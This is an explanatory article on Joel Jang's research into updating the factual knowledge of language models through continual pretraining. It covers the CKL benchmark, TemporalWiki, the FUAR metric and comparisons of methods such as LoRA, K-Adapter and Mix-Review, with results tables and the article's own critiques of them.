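# Joel Jang's work on continual knowledge learning: the CKL benchmark and TemporalWiki

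## How language models store facts and how those facts can be updated

A language model is a neural network trained to predict words, and its weights store many facts about the world as it stood when its training text was written. Continual knowledge learning is the problem of keeping those facts current by training the model further on new text, without losing older facts that still hold. *Towards Continual Knowledge Learning of Language Models* (Jang, Ye and colleagues, 2021) named the problem and introduced a benchmark for it, CKL. *TemporalWiki* (Jang, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduced a second benchmark, built from monthly copies of Wikipedia. Jang later worked on deleting chosen text from a model.

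Joel Jang did this work between 2021 and 2023 as a master's student under Minjoon Seo at KAIST. Jang then started a doctorate at the University of Washington before moving to Nvidia's GEAR Lab, and leads a team there working on world models for robot learning.

### Facts in the weights, and how to test for them

During training the network receives text with a word missing and produces a probability for every word that might fill the gap. The training procedure then nudges the weights so that the right word becomes more probable. Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2019), in *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?*, give the example of a sentence about Dante's birth in 1265 with the city masked. To do well on many sentences like that one, the weights have to link Dante with Florence. Nobody enters the fact; it is a by-product of word prediction. The same holds for models that read from left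 to right, which assign a text of words $w_1, \dots, w_N$ the probability

$$p(w_1,\dots,w_N)=\prod_t p(w_t \mid w_{t-1},\dots,w_1).$$

Each factual sentence in the training text bears on the weights through one or more of these factors.

A language model has no entry for Dante that an engineer could look up and overwrite. In 2021, Jang and colleagues thought it extremely difficult to say where in the network a given fact is stored, though some later research treats certain layers as a kind of key-value memory. The practical way to find out which facts a model has stored is to test it with questions.

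Petroni and colleagues tested language models' factual knowledge with cloze probes, sentences with a blank for the model to fill. Their test set, LAMA (LAnguage Model Analysis), uses facts stored as triples of subject, relation and object, such as (Dante, born-in, Florence). For each relation they wrote a template by hand, such as "[S] was born in [O]", then filled in the subject and hid the object. Most of the facts come from Wikidata, the structured database that accompanies Wikipedia, and cover 41 relations with up to 1,000 facts each. By their definition, a model "knows" a fact if it predicts the hidden object. They measured this with precision at k, which counts a probe as correct if the right word is among the model's k most probable ones. On a set of general questions reworded as cloze sentences, Google's BERT had the answer in its top ten 57.1% of the time, compared with 63.5% for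 a system built with task-specific supervision.

A model may fail on one phrasing of a template and succeed on another, so Petroni and colleagues regard their scores as a lower bound on the model's knowledge. But scores can also be too high. The review *Relational World Knowledge Representation in Contextual Language Models* (2021) collects evidence that BERT can guess answers from surface cues, and that its accuracy drops steeply when the prompt includes irrelevant statements or negations. The irrelevant material can be as short as one word, as in "Talk? Birds can [MASK]," a probe from *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models* (2019). An absolute LAMA score is therefore a rough guide. The difference between two versions of one model on the same probes is easier to trust, and Jang's benchmarks depend on such differences. However, further training may also change how well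 a model handles fill-in-the-blank prompts.

Two measures recur in Jang's work. Exact match (EM) is the percentage of probes on which the model's answer is identical to the reference answer. Perplexity measures how improbable a model finds a text:

$$\mathrm{PPL}=\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\log p(w_t \mid w_{t-1},\dots,w_1)\Big).$$

A perplexity of 20 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely words, so lower is better. Perplexity captures gradual changes that exact match misses, because exact match gives no credit for a near miss. But the perplexity of a correct answer can fall by half while the model still assigns a higher probability to a wrong one.

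### Why the facts go out of date, and what can be done

The main model in the CKL paper is Google's T5, which was first trained on a web crawl from April 2019. Jang and colleagues use three examples to show how the passage of time affects such a model's knowledge. Barack Obama was born in Honolulu, and that will not change. Cristiano Ronaldo played for Juventus at the time of the crawl but moved to Manchester United in 2021. The 2020 US presidential election had not yet happened in 2019, so no prompt can retrieve its winner from the model's weights. A good update would keep the first fact, replace the second and add the third.

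Retraining from scratch on newly collected text, the obvious remedy for outdated facts, is very expensive, and Jang and colleagues add that it may not work. If the text includes years of pages that place Ronaldo at Juventus and only a few weeks' worth that place him at Manchester United, the model may still assign the older answer a higher probability.

Retrieval leaves the weights as they are. When a question comes in, a program searches a document store or the web and gives the results to the model along with the question, so updating the system means replacing documents. Fact editing changes the weights to update chosen facts. Zhang, Fang and colleagues (2023), in *How Do Large Language Models Capture the Ever-changing World Knowledge?*, describe two ways to do this. One trains a second network to predict the shift $\Delta\theta$ to add to the weights $\theta$. The other locates the part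 of the network that produces the fact and alters the weights there. The best-known examples of this second approach are ROME and its successor MEMIT, which can change thousands of facts together. Both approaches require someone to supply the list of facts to change.

Continual pretraining, the option Jang studied, further trains an existing model on a much smaller body of new text, using the same kind of word prediction as the original training. It doesn't require a list of facts to update, and the amount of computation depends on the amount of new text.

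In the CKL paper, Jang and colleagues argue against relying on retrieval alone, citing two studies from 2021. In one, models gave false answers despite having the updated information, and in the other, this problem was worse in larger models. Jang and colleagues repeated the argument in 2022 and suggested that the errors may occur because outdated knowledge in the weights conflicts with the retrieved text. This is a good reason to update the weights as well as retrieving, but a much weaker reason to do without retrieval, and the evidence concerns the models of that time.

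*Bring Your Own Knowledge*, a more recent survey by Wang, Stoll and colleagues (2025), treats the options as complements. It recommends editing for precise corrections, retrieval for facts that change often, and continual learning for large bodies of new material. Only retrieval works when the user cannot access the model's weights. Editing degrades a model as edits accumulate, retrieval depends on the quality of the search, and continual learning is expensive and gives little control over any particular fact. The survey lists conflicts between old and new knowledge as an open problem, so Jang's objection has not been resolved. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison is largely theoretical because no benchmark tests all the methods under the same conditions.

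### Catastrophic forgetting

Continual pretraining can erase old facts because the same weights store many facts at once. Each training step adjusts the weights to make the new text more probable, without accounting for the old text. If changing the weights that link Obama to Honolulu helps the model predict this month's news, training will change them, even if that weakens the link. Researchers call this loss of earlier knowledge catastrophic forgetting.

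Barely training a model on new data could prevent it from forgetting old knowledge, but then it would learn nothing new. The ability to keep old knowledge is called stability, and the ability to take in new knowledge is called plasticity. Improving one tends to reduce the other.

Remedies for forgetting fall into three families: regularisation penalises changes to the old weights, rehearsal mixes old data into the new, and parameter expansion adds new weights and freezes old ones. All three long predate large language models and were mostly used for networks that learn a series of separate tasks. Jang and colleagues argue that the classic versions transfer badly to language models. Regularisation has to work out which weights mattered for the earlier task, rehearsal stores too few samples to represent a whole web crawl, and expansion assumes a sequence of labelled tasks. They therefore chose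 four methods already adapted to pretrained language models, and both benchmarks test all four.

### RecAdam and Mix-Review

RecAdam is the regularisation method. Let $\theta^*$ be the old weights. Close to $\theta^*$ the loss on the old text is shaped roughly like a bowl, steep in some directions and shallow in others. An earlier method, elastic weight consolidation, estimates a steepness $F_i$ for each weight and makes movement in the steep directions expensive, with a penalty proportional to $\sum_i F_i(\theta_i-\theta_i^*)^2$. Estimating $F_i$ takes the old training data, which is often unavailable or too large to process again. Chen, Hou and colleagues (2020), in *Recall and Learn*, replaced all the separate values with a single constant $\gamma$:

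$$\mathrm{Loss}_{\text{old}}=\tfrac{1}{2}\gamma\sum_i(\theta_i-\theta_i^*)^2.$$

This method needs only a copy of the old weights, but it protects all weights equally, regardless of how many facts depend on each one.

The penalty then relaxes over time. At training step $t$ the total loss is

$$\mathrm{Loss}=\lambda(t)\,\mathrm{Loss}_{\text{new}}+(1-\lambda(t))\,\mathrm{Loss}_{\text{old}},\qquad \lambda(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-k(t-t_0)}}.$$

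At first $\lambda$ is close to 0 and the penalty dominates. The two terms count equally at step $t_0$, and after that the term for the new text increasingly dominates. The constant $k$ controls how quickly this shift happens. RecAdam is named after Adam, a standard training algorithm that rescales the gradient of each weight separately. RecAdam applies the penalty outside that rescaling, so the pull towards the old value has the same strength for every weight.

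RecAdam's protection fades early in training. Jang and colleagues took their settings from Chen and colleagues: $\gamma$ of 5,000, $t_0$ between 100 and 1,000, and $k$ between 0.05 and 1. Even with the latest midpoint ($t_0 = 1{,}000$) and the gentlest slope ($k = 0.05$), $1-\lambda$ falls to about two in a billion by step 1,400. The main CKL run has 25,000 steps, so RecAdam amounts to ordinary training for more than nine-tenths of it. The design made sense for its original purpose, which was to improve performance on a new task rather than to preserve old facts for their own sake. It beat plain fine-tuning on seven of eight language-understanding tasks.

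Mix-Review, the rehearsal method, comes from research on chatbots by He, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing the Forgetting Problem in Pretrain-Finetuning of Open-domain Dialogue Response Models*. In every pass through the new data, it mixes in a random sample of the old. The mix-ratio sets the size of the sample relative to the new data, and the mix-decay shrinks it after each pass. With 100,000 new utterances, a ratio of 4 and a decay of 0.9, the first pass includes 400,000 old utterances, the second 360,000 and the third 324,000. The loss is

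$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{new}}+\text{mix-ratio}\cdot\mathcal{L}_{\text{old}}.$$

He and colleagues tested it by prompting models about 365 search terms that trended in 2016 and scoring the overlap between each output and a reference description. The pretrained model scored 0.347. After fine-tuning on three dialogue collections, models scored between 0.162 and 0.207 with ordinary fine-tuning and between 0.223 and 0.396 with Mix-Review. Penalizing changes to the pretrained weights also helped, but less than Mix-Review on all three collections. Some of the drop after ordinary fine-tuning may come from the prompts, because the pretrained model got news-style prompts and the fine-tuned models got conversational ones.

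Mix-Review assumes access to the original pretraining text. In the CKL experiments, Jang and colleagues used English Wikipedia in place of that text, although T5 had also been trained on a far more varied web crawl. They ran Mix-Review on sixteen GPUs and the other methods on four. Their appendix lists a mix-decay of 4 and a mix-ratio of 0.7, but these values are almost certainly swapped, since He and colleagues report a mix-ratio of 4 and a mix-decay of 0.7. TemporalWiki uses a mix-ratio of 2.

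### LoRA and K-Adapter

The two remaining methods belong to the parameter-expansion family. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, start from the guess that adapting a model requires only a simple change to each weight matrix. A layer normally multiplies its input $x$ by a matrix $W_0$ with $d$ rows and $k$ columns. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) freezes $W_0$ and adds a second path:

$$h=W_0x+BAx.$$

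Here $B$ has $d$ rows and $r$ columns, $A$ has $r$ rows and $k$ columns, and the rank $r$ is much smaller than $d$ or $k$. Training changes only $A$ and $B$. For a 1,024 by 1,024 matrix and a rank of 4, $A$ and $B$ together contain 8,192 numbers, while the full matrix contains about a million. $B$ starts at zero, so the adapted model is at first identical to the old one. After training, $BA$ can be added to $W_0$ and the sum stored as a single matrix, so the model runs as fast as before.

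Hu and colleagues designed LoRA to fine-tune models with fewer computing resources, and it became very popular for that purpose. *A Survey on LoRA of Large Language Models* (Mao, Ge and colleagues, 2024) describes the growth of the literature as exponential. LoRA keeps the old weights, and subtracting $BA$ restores the old model. But while $BA$ is in place, it acts on every input, including questions about Obama's birthplace, so LoRA may not prevent forgetting.

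*K-Adapter* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2020) adds whole layers to a frozen model. Wang and colleagues froze RoBERTa, which has 355 million parameters, and attached beside it an adapter, a smaller network of about 42 million parameters with layers at three depths. Each adapter layer takes in the frozen model's output at that depth and the output of the previous adapter layer. The adapter's final output is then combined with the frozen model's. Wang and colleagues trained one adapter on facts and another on grammar, and kept the two unconnected so that training the second could not overwrite the first. Jang and colleagues simplified the design by making each adapter a single ordinary layer of the kind the model already has, and they tried using two and three adapters.

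T5 has an encoder, which processes the input, and a decoder, which produces the answer. Jang and colleagues froze only the encoder, because they got a better balance of old and new knowledge when the decoder could train. As a result, 403 million of the 738 million parameters in their LoRA version were trainable, and all but about a million of those were original decoder weights. The K-Adapter version with two added layers had 427 million trainable parameters out of 762 million. In their experiments with GPT-2, an OpenAI model that has only a decoder, they froze all the original weights, which is closer to the methods as first proposed.

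Unlike LoRA's matrices, added layers cannot be merged into the old weights, so they use extra memory and time whenever the model runs. In TemporalWiki, the adapters added 103 million parameters to GPT-2's 774 million. Jang and colleagues added them once and kept training the same ones each month. This keeps the model's size constant, but each month's training can overwrite what the adapters learned the month before.

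## The Continual Knowledge Learning benchmark: retained, updated and new facts

Jang and colleagues designed the CKL benchmark to measure how a round of continual pretraining changes a model's knowledge. They started from a T5 model with 737 million parameters that had been trained on C4, the web crawl from April 2019, and then on a copy of Wikipedia from May 2020. They trained it further on CC-RecentNews, which contains 221,779 news articles from May 2020 to April 2021. The articles total about 168 million tokens (words or pieces of words), roughly a 750th of C4, and the main run passed through them four times in 25,000 steps. Before and after this training, they tested the model on four sets of cloze (fill-in-the-blank) probes, without first training it on that format.

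### The four test sets

InvariantLAMA uses 17,474 probes to test whether the model keeps time-invariant facts, which later text should not contradict. Jang and colleagues took 28 relations from LAMA, such as place of birth, native language and manufacturer. They left out relations like "works for" and removed probes whose answer overlaps with the subject's name.

UpdatedLAMA (924 probes) covers facts that changed, and NewLAMA (797 probes) covers facts missing from the old text, C4. Both come from the same procedure, which can be illustrated with an UpdatedLAMA item that asks for the prime minister of "England". For an item like this, a program generated questions from a news article, and a crowd worker picked one about something recent. The article's answer was Boris Johnson. The worker turned the question into a cloze sentence, and the original T5 filled in the blank. One of eleven hired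 annotators then searched C4 for T5's answer. If T5 had answered "Theresa May" and C4 supported that, the item went into UpdatedLAMA with both names. If C4 did not support T5's answer, the annotator looked there for another one. The item went into UpdatedLAMA if the annotator found a name other than Johnson, and into NewLAMA if they found no answer. If they found Johnson, the item was discarded.

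The annotators searched only C4, although T5's training data also included Wikipedia as of May 2020. Johnson had been prime minister for ten months by then, so this "update" was already in the model's training text. Other published examples also fit the definitions badly. NewLAMA includes a question about who founded bitcoin, and one UpdatedLAMA item lists Martin Van Buren, who left office in 1829, as the old governor of New York and Andrew Cuomo as the new one.

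NewLAMA-Easy (11,177 probes) was built without the search of C4. Crowd workers chose sentences containing information that people were unlikely to know before May 2020, and picked a name to hide in each one. Software rewrote each sentence to make sense on its own, then paraphrased it by translating it into German and back. An item stayed in if two workers both answered with the hidden name. These probes are three times as long as NewLAMA's and more like the news articles in the training text.

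### FUAR

FUAR, the forgotten / (updated + acquired) ratio, combines losses and gains in one number. If $I$, $U$ and $N$ are the exact-match scores on InvariantLAMA, UpdatedLAMA and NewLAMA, then for a single update

$$\mathrm{FUAR}=\frac{\max(0,\;I_{\text{before}}-I_{\text{after}})}{\max(0,\;U_{\text{after}}-U_{\text{before}})+\max(0,\;N_{\text{after}}-N_{\text{before}})}.$$

Lower is better, and 0 means no measured forgetting. If the denominator is zero, Jang and colleagues record "no gain", the worst result. For plain continued training, with no measure against forgetting, the ratio is

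$$\frac{24.17-12.89}{(10.17-1.62)+(3.77-1.88)}=\frac{11.28}{10.44}=1.08.$$

The scores are percentages of test sets with very different sizes, so a value of 1 doesn't mean that one old fact is forgotten for each fact updated or gained, as Jang and colleagues interpret it. They don't convert the percentages into counts, but 11.28% of 17,474 is about 1,970 probes lost, against 79 gained on UpdatedLAMA and 15 on NewLAMA, or about 21 lost for each one gained. This ratio doesn't measure the true trade-off between forgetting and learning either, because the size of each set reflects how easy its probes were to collect.

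FUAR can still rank methods on the same tests, but its value depends heavily on which tests are included. With NewLAMA-Easy in place of NewLAMA, plain training scores 0.71. An appendix to the CKL paper seems to make this swap by accident. It repeats the results with F1, which gives partial credit for overlapping words, and labels the ratios as using NewLAMA, but the ratios match the printed scores only when calculated with NewLAMA-Easy.

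FUAR also misses forgetting that is offset by gains on other old facts. Öncel, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs*, counted gains and losses separately. After further training, the open model OLMo2-7B went from wrong to right on 26.0% of true/false questions about events before its cutoff, and from right to wrong on 9.3%. Some of those changes must be lucky or unlucky guesses, but FUAR would record no forgetting because the gains outnumber the losses.

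### Results with T5

Besides RecAdam, Mix-Review, LoRA and K-Adapter, Jang and colleagues tested their own method, Modular. It freezes T5's encoder and adds a second, much smaller encoder that starts with random weights. An extra layer converts the small encoder's output to the width of the large encoder's output, and the decoder receives the sum of the two. Training changes the small encoder and the decoder.

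The last column of the table below is derived from the scores and the test set sizes and does not appear in the CKL paper.

| Method | InvariantLAMA | UpdatedLAMA | NewLAMA | NewLAMA-Easy | FUAR | Probes lost per probe gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 24.17 | 1.62 | 1.88 | 10.32 | – | – |
| Plain training | 12.89 | 10.17 | 3.77 | 17.75 | 1.08 | 21 |
| RecAdam | 13.20 | 12.55 | 4.02 | 17.85 | 0.84 | 16 |
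| Mix-Review | 13.92 | 6.49 | 2.89 | 14.86 | 1.74 | 34 |
| LoRA | 16.58 | 12.77 | 4.52 | 19.56 | 0.55 | 11 |
| K-Adapter, 2 layers | 19.59 | 12.34 | 5.03 | 18.75 | 0.33 | 6.4 |
| K-Adapter, 3 layers | 19.76 | 12.66 | 4.02 | 19.00 | 0.33 | 6.5 |
| Modular | 20.29 | 12.66 | 4.65 | 19.24 | 0.28 | 5.5 |

The methods that add parameters do better mainly because they forget less. RecAdam does about as well as they do on updated facts. The NewLAMA scores provide little evidence, because the model got only 15 of 797 probes right before training, 30 after plain training and 40 with the best K-Adapter. The table does not report variation between runs, but the paper reports a smaller experiment twice under nominally the same settings, and K-Adapter scores 18.16 on InvariantLAMA in one table and 16.46 in the other. Modular leads K-Adapter by much less than this 1.7-point difference, but it leads plain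 training by more.

All methods did better on updated facts than on new ones. To find out why, Jang and colleagues compared 67 probes from each set that had the same people as answers, and the gap remained. One UpdatedLAMA probe covers who is governor of Minnesota this year, while a NewLAMA probe covers which governor of Minnesota is calling for the evacuation of St. Paul. Jang and colleagues think general facts like the first appear in the news more often than details like the second.

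A wrong answer on InvariantLAMA doesn't prove that the model has lost the fact. After two passes through the news, the model with plain training still gave "French" as Yvonne Monlaur's native language, but it answered "Khmer" after the third pass and "Malaya" after the fourth. Jang and colleagues also fine-tuned the updated models on KILT, a collection of 11 Wikipedia-based datasets. On a relation-extraction test without fine-tuning on the tested relations, plain training cut the score from 4.40 to 2.04, much like the fall on InvariantLAMA. On most of the other datasets the loss was small, and Modular beat the original T5 on six of the 11. Fine-tuning may have taught the lost facts again or made facts still in the weights easier to retrieve, but the experiment can't show which.

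### Learning rates and repeated updates

The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the weights. With a tenth of the news and a rate of 0.00001, plain training scored 19.15 on InvariantLAMA and 13.56 on NewLAMA-Easy. At 0.001, the rate in the main run, it scored 11.19 and 18.77. A lower rate therefore preserves more old facts but adds fewer new ones, and some of K-Adapter's advantage could come from a similar effect. However, at a rate of 0.0001, K-Adapter learned about as much as plain training (14.93 against 15.21 on NewLAMA-Easy) and retained more (19.93 against 17.45 on InvariantLAMA). That 2.5-point lead is much smaller than the one in the main table.

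A model in use would need many updates, so Jang and colleagues split the same tenth of the news by date and trained on the earlier articles, then on the later ones. Every method led to more forgetting than in a single run with the same articles and number of steps. The InvariantLAMA score dropped from 11.86 in the single run to 9.40 in the split run for plain training, from 18.16 to 15.78 for the two-layer K-Adapter, and from 16.40 to 14.66 for Modular. Jang and colleagues suggest that restarting the learning-rate schedule for each batch may be part of the cause.

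Models also forgot some facts from the earlier articles after training on the later ones. On probes about the earlier batch, plain training's score fell from 20.60 after that batch to 14.37 after the next, and the two-layer K-Adapter's fell from 20.60 to 16.07. Only Mix-Review improved, from 15.88 to 17.20. The FUAR that Jang and colleagues report for this experiment excludes these losses because it counts only forgetting of the original text. The Modular method adds 36 million parameters with each batch.

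### GPT-2 and light-tuning

Jang and colleagues repeated the small experiment with GPT-2, which processes text from left to right and so cannot use later words to fill a blank at the start of a sentence. Most probes for new facts have the blank there, so the researchers used question versions of NewLAMA-Easy instead. They also light-tuned each model with a single pass through 5,000 examples in the test's format, which is meant to teach the format without teaching the answers.

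On InvariantLAMA, GPT-2 scored 38.11 before the update, 35.88 after plain training, 37.99 with LoRA and 38.93 with Mix-Review. Since Mix-Review ended above the starting score, its FUAR is 0, the best possible, compared with 0.06 for LoRA. With T5, Mix-Review had the worst FUAR. Mix-Review also learned the least with GPT-2. Its score on the new questions rose from 4.37 to 5.57, while LoRA's reached 6.23. A method that loses nothing on InvariantLAMA gets a FUAR of 0 however little it learns, provided it learns something.

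Jang and colleagues think light-tuning helped Mix-Review recover old facts, which is plausible because the tuning examples used the same 28 relations as InvariantLAMA. GPT-2 also trained at a tenth of T5's learning rate. At T5's rate, GPT-2 ended below its starting scores on both tests with plain training, RecAdam and Mix-Review. The two models' results therefore differ for several reasons, and can't show which method suits which architecture.

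### Is parameter expansion necessary?

Jang and colleagues conclude in their abstract that parameter expansion "is necessary to reliably retain and learn knowledge simultaneously". The T5 results support this only weakly, because all the expansion methods also trained the original decoder, and in the LoRA version nearly all the trainable weights were original ones. The main table has no run that freezes the encoder without adding parameters, so freezing alone might explain much of LoRA's advantage. The GPT-2 runs are a fairer test because their expansion methods froze all the original weights. In those runs, expansion beat plain training, but so did Mix-Review, which adds no parameters.

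Later experiments with the same T5 model reversed part of the ranking. In *Online Continual Knowledge Learning for Language Models*, Wu, Shi and colleagues (2023) trained it with a single pass over a stream of short factual sentences from Wikidata. The model answered 17.17% of questions correctly with LoRA and 16.19% with plain training, but only 8.55% with Modular and 6.71% with K-Adapter. One pass may be too little for new layers to become useful, whereas LoRA starts as an exact copy of the old model. With a smaller T5, K-Adapter forgot a little less than plain training but also learned less.

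Research on LoRA itself has mostly tested skills rather than knowledge of facts. In *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (2024), after training on 20 billion tokens of code, a model scored 0.617 on general tests with LoRA and 0.545 with full training. With mathematics instead of code, the scores were almost equal, at 0.616 and 0.613. *Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports a much bigger difference for BERT on a series of language tasks, with average forgetting of 0.6% with LoRA and 19.9% with full training. But LoRA's final accuracy was lower, at 59.5% compared with 64.5%.

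Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, found instead that LoRA tended to forget more than full fine-tuning when they trained models on one task after another. They traced this to what they call intruder dimensions. A weight matrix can be broken down into directions, each with a strength, and LoRA often adds strong directions unlike any in the original matrix. Weakening these after training restored much of the lost ability while barely reducing performance on the new task. With some learning rates and scaling factors, LoRA forgot more than full fine-tuning even after training on a single task.

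Training length may explain some of the disagreement. *A Dynamical Theory of LoRA in Continual Learning* (2026) analyses a simplified network and finds that LoRA protects old knowledge only until the network's units have specialised in the first task, after which it forgets as much as full training. LoRA can also be combined with regularisation. *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025) reduces LoRA's forgetting with a penalty on the added weights, using a small sample of substitute data to estimate which changes would do the most damage.

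The strongest evidence against the claim that extra parameters are necessary comes from plain training on more varied text. Öncel and colleagues trained six open models, with one to eight billion parameters, on educational web pages collected after each model's cutoff. Five of the six improved on questions about both earlier and later events, and LoRA with a high enough rank did as well as full training. The researchers credit the overlap between old and new web crawls, since only 30–40% of the addresses in each crawl were new. CC-RecentNews contained only recent news, so old facts were far less likely to reappear in T5's training. Öncel and colleagues' tests were also easier, with true/false and multiple-choice questions instead of fill-in-the-blank ones. Even so, whether a model needs extra parameters seems to depend on the text it trains on.

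### Does repeated text cause forgetting?

Jang and colleagues also conclude that seeing the same text repeatedly is a critical cause of forgetting. With plain training, the model scored 12.89 on InvariantLAMA after four passes through all the news, 11.86 after eight passes through a random tenth of it, and 9.68 after eight passes through the earlier articles in that tenth. The shorter runs forgot more, so the number of training steps cannot explain the difference.

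But the amount of text changed too. Both of the smaller runs made eight passes, so repetition can't explain the drop from 11.86 to 9.68 between them. The drop also occurred only with plain training. LoRA, Mix-Review, Modular and both versions of K-Adapter all scored higher after the smallest run than after the run on the full tenth.

The comparison between training on all the news and training on a tenth of it is more consistent. Every method except Mix-Review forgot more when trained on the tenth, even though that training took only a fifth as many steps. Either repetition or the narrower range of text could be the cause. Separating the two would require training on several amounts of text and varying the number of passes over each. Jang and colleagues plotted scores after every pass, which helps, but the learning rate fell at a different pace in each run.

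### Choosing what to learn and when to start

Ordinary training gives every token equal weight, although most contain no new information. Seo, Lee and Yeo (2024), in *Train-Attention*, give the example "The president of the US is Biden", where only the last word is new to the model. Learning to predict the other words changes the model's parameters for little benefit. Their method adds a second network that gives each token a weight between 0 and 1. To train this network, they update the language model on a document using those weights, test it on a related question, and adjust the second network to reduce the error. They then reset the language model and repeat with another document.

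Seo and colleagues tested token weighting on their own benchmark, LAMA-CKL, after excluding the original CKL benchmark as not publicly available. LAMA-CKL has 500 facts that the model gets wrong, from relations that change over time, and 500 that it gets right, from Jang's 28 time-invariant relations. Because the sets are the same size, their percentages can be compared directly, unlike those used in FUAR. Llama 2 with seven billion parameters and a memory-saving form of LoRA learned 11.5% of the new facts and kept 81.7% of the old ones. With token weighting, it learned 42.9% and kept 89.8%, and needed four passes instead of 16. K-Adapter learned 12.6% and kept 99.8%. Seo and colleagues attribute this to its weights hardly changing, but it still learned slightly more than LoRA without token weighting and forgot far less.

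Token weighting has an advantage over the other methods because the second network trains on questions like those in the test. When Seo and colleagues gave weight only to the answer, the model learned 54.7%, which they treat as the upper limit. A developer who doesn't know what users will ask should expect less.

The choice of starting model matters as well. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Entropy Decay during Language Model Pretraining Hinders New Knowledge Acquisition*, a paper that Jang co-wrote, compared versions of the open model OLMo saved at different points in its original training. They treat part of each layer as a store of memory vectors, which the layer mixes in varying amounts. If $p_{l,i}$ is the average share of vector $i$ in layer $l$, the knowledge entropy is

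$$H=-\sum_l\sum_i p_{l,i}\log p_{l,i}.$$

Knowledge entropy is high when the model draws on many vectors and low when it relies on a few. It fell steadily during training. Kim and colleagues then took each saved version of the model and trained it further on medical abstracts mixed with 130 invented passages. Versions saved later in the original training learned less from the passages, and their scores on six general tests dropped more.

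Entropy correlated with learning at 0.94 and with forgetting at −0.96, but any two quantities that change steadily during training will correlate strongly. An experiment gives better evidence. When Kim and colleagues boosted the least active half of the vectors in the final version, it learned more and forgot less, though it still did worse than a mid-training version with similar entropy. They recommend starting updates from such a mid-training version, which is practical mainly for developers who have kept one. Öncel and colleagues found a similar pattern across finished models, where those trained on more tokens per parameter gained less from new text, with one exception.

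## TemporalWiki: monthly tests built from Wikipedia and Wikidata

The CKL benchmark goes out of date because models trained on later text have already seen the news it tests. A new edition would require more crowd workers and hired annotators. Jang and colleagues designed TemporalWiki to remove this human labour. Wikimedia, the foundation that runs Wikipedia and Wikidata, publishes monthly copies of both, called snapshots. A program compares each month's snapshots with the previous month's and uses the differences to produce new training text and test questions. Jang and colleagues released datasets for August to December 2021, along with the code for making later ones.

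### The training text: TWiki-Diffsets

The program matches Wikipedia articles by their ID numbers. If an article is missing from the older snapshot, the program adds all of it to the training set. If an article is in both snapshots, the program compares the two versions paragraph by paragraph. It adds a whole paragraph if none of its sentences appear in the old version, and otherwise adds only the sentences that differ. For example, the training set for November to December 2021 includes a sentence from the article on LifeBank, a lender in the Philippines, that had been updated to raise the number of branches from 520 to 536.

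One month's differences contain about 350 million tokens from some 300,000 articles, compared with 4.6 billion tokens from 6.3 million articles in a full snapshot. The training set contains no record of sentences that editors removed, a gap that Jang and colleagues acknowledge.

### The test facts: TWiki-Probes

The test questions come from Wikidata's triples of subject, relation and object. For each subject $s$, let $P(s)$ be the set of relation–object pairs in the older snapshot. The program labels each triple in the newer snapshot as follows:

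$$(s,r,o)\ \text{is}\ \begin{cases}\text{unchanged} & \text{if } (r,o)\in P(s),\\ \text{changed} & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

"Changed" therefore covers both replaced facts and entirely new ones, which CKL tests separately.

The basketball player Mario Chalmers signed with Indios de Mayagüez on 27 September 2021. The triple (Mario Chalmers, member of sports team, Indios de Mayagüez) is in October's Wikidata and not in September's, so the program labels it as changed. It then checks that Chalmers's Wikipedia article contributed text to that month's training set and that the team's name appears in the article. Without this step, many probes would test facts that are absent from the training text.

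The program then drops a triple if the subject's name and the answer overlap, with either one containing the other, or if the answer is longer than five words. It also limits any one subject to 1% of the set and any one relation or answer to 5%. The Chalmers triple passes, and the finished probe is its three parts run together. The test measures the model's perplexity on this probe.

Between August and September, the program found 1,209,272 changed triples. Matching them to Wikipedia left 2,329, and the filters reduced those to 1,776, or about one in 680 of the original number. The unchanged set started as a random sample of 514,017 triples and ended with 6,935.

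### When an edit is not a change in the world

*How Stable is Knowledge Base Knowledge?* (2022) gives three reasons why an entry in a database like Wikidata may change: the world changed, an editor added an old fact late, or an editor corrected a mistake. TemporalWiki's program can't distinguish these cases. Jang and colleagues print four changed facts as examples. Two of them, Chalmers's move and an actor's death in Rome, are real events from September 2021. The third records that the book *Out of Shadows* exists in Spanish, but the matching Wikipedia sentence dates the translation only as "later". The fourth records that *Shang-Chi* is a film.

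Jang and colleagues acknowledge this limit, and later work suggests it is serious. *MQuAKE* (2023), a test of fact editing, compares Wikidata from April 2021 and April 2023. Most of the differences came from reclassification, such as relabelling the *Encyclopédie* from "encyclopedia" to "written work". The researchers therefore picked six relations by hand, such as head of government, where a new value probably reflected a real event. *WikiFactDiff* (2024) labels facts as new, obsolete or static according to when they were true, and covers 327,000 updates between January 2021 and February 2023.

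TemporalWiki's "unchanged" label has the opposite problem. Wikidata usually keeps a player's former teams and adds an end date, which the labelling rule doesn't use. So one of Chalmers's old teams would count as an unchanged fact, and a model would score well for still linking him with it.

### Full snapshots or differences?

Jang and colleagues first trained GPT-2 Large on the August 2021 snapshot for four passes. They then updated this initial model each month from September to December. One version trained on every full snapshot and another only on the differences. Four more trained on the differences with RecAdam, Mix-Review, LoRA or K-Adapter. The table shows the average perplexity (lower is better) on each month's probes, followed by the separate figures for unchanged and changed facts.

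| Training | Hours per update | September | October | November | December |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (initial model) | 0 | 375 (386 / 365) | 386 (357 / 416) | 386 (351 / 421) | 405 (357 / 452) |
| Full snapshots | 24 | 370 (379 / 360) | 413 (389 / 437) | 360 (337 / 383) | 408 (381 / 435) |
| Differences only | 2.5 | 347 (409 / 284) | 373 (410 / 337) | 416 (465 / 368) | 378 (392 / 365) |
| RecAdam | 4 | 306 (358 / 253) | 341 (376 / 307) | 389 (439 / 338) | 379 (401 / 357) |
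| Mix-Review | 6 | 306 (338 / 275) | 388 (394 / 381) | 373 (376 / 370) | 319 (314 / 323) |
| LoRA | 2 | 360 (387 / 333) | 365 (360 / 371) | 387 (382 / 392) | 385 (361 / 408) |
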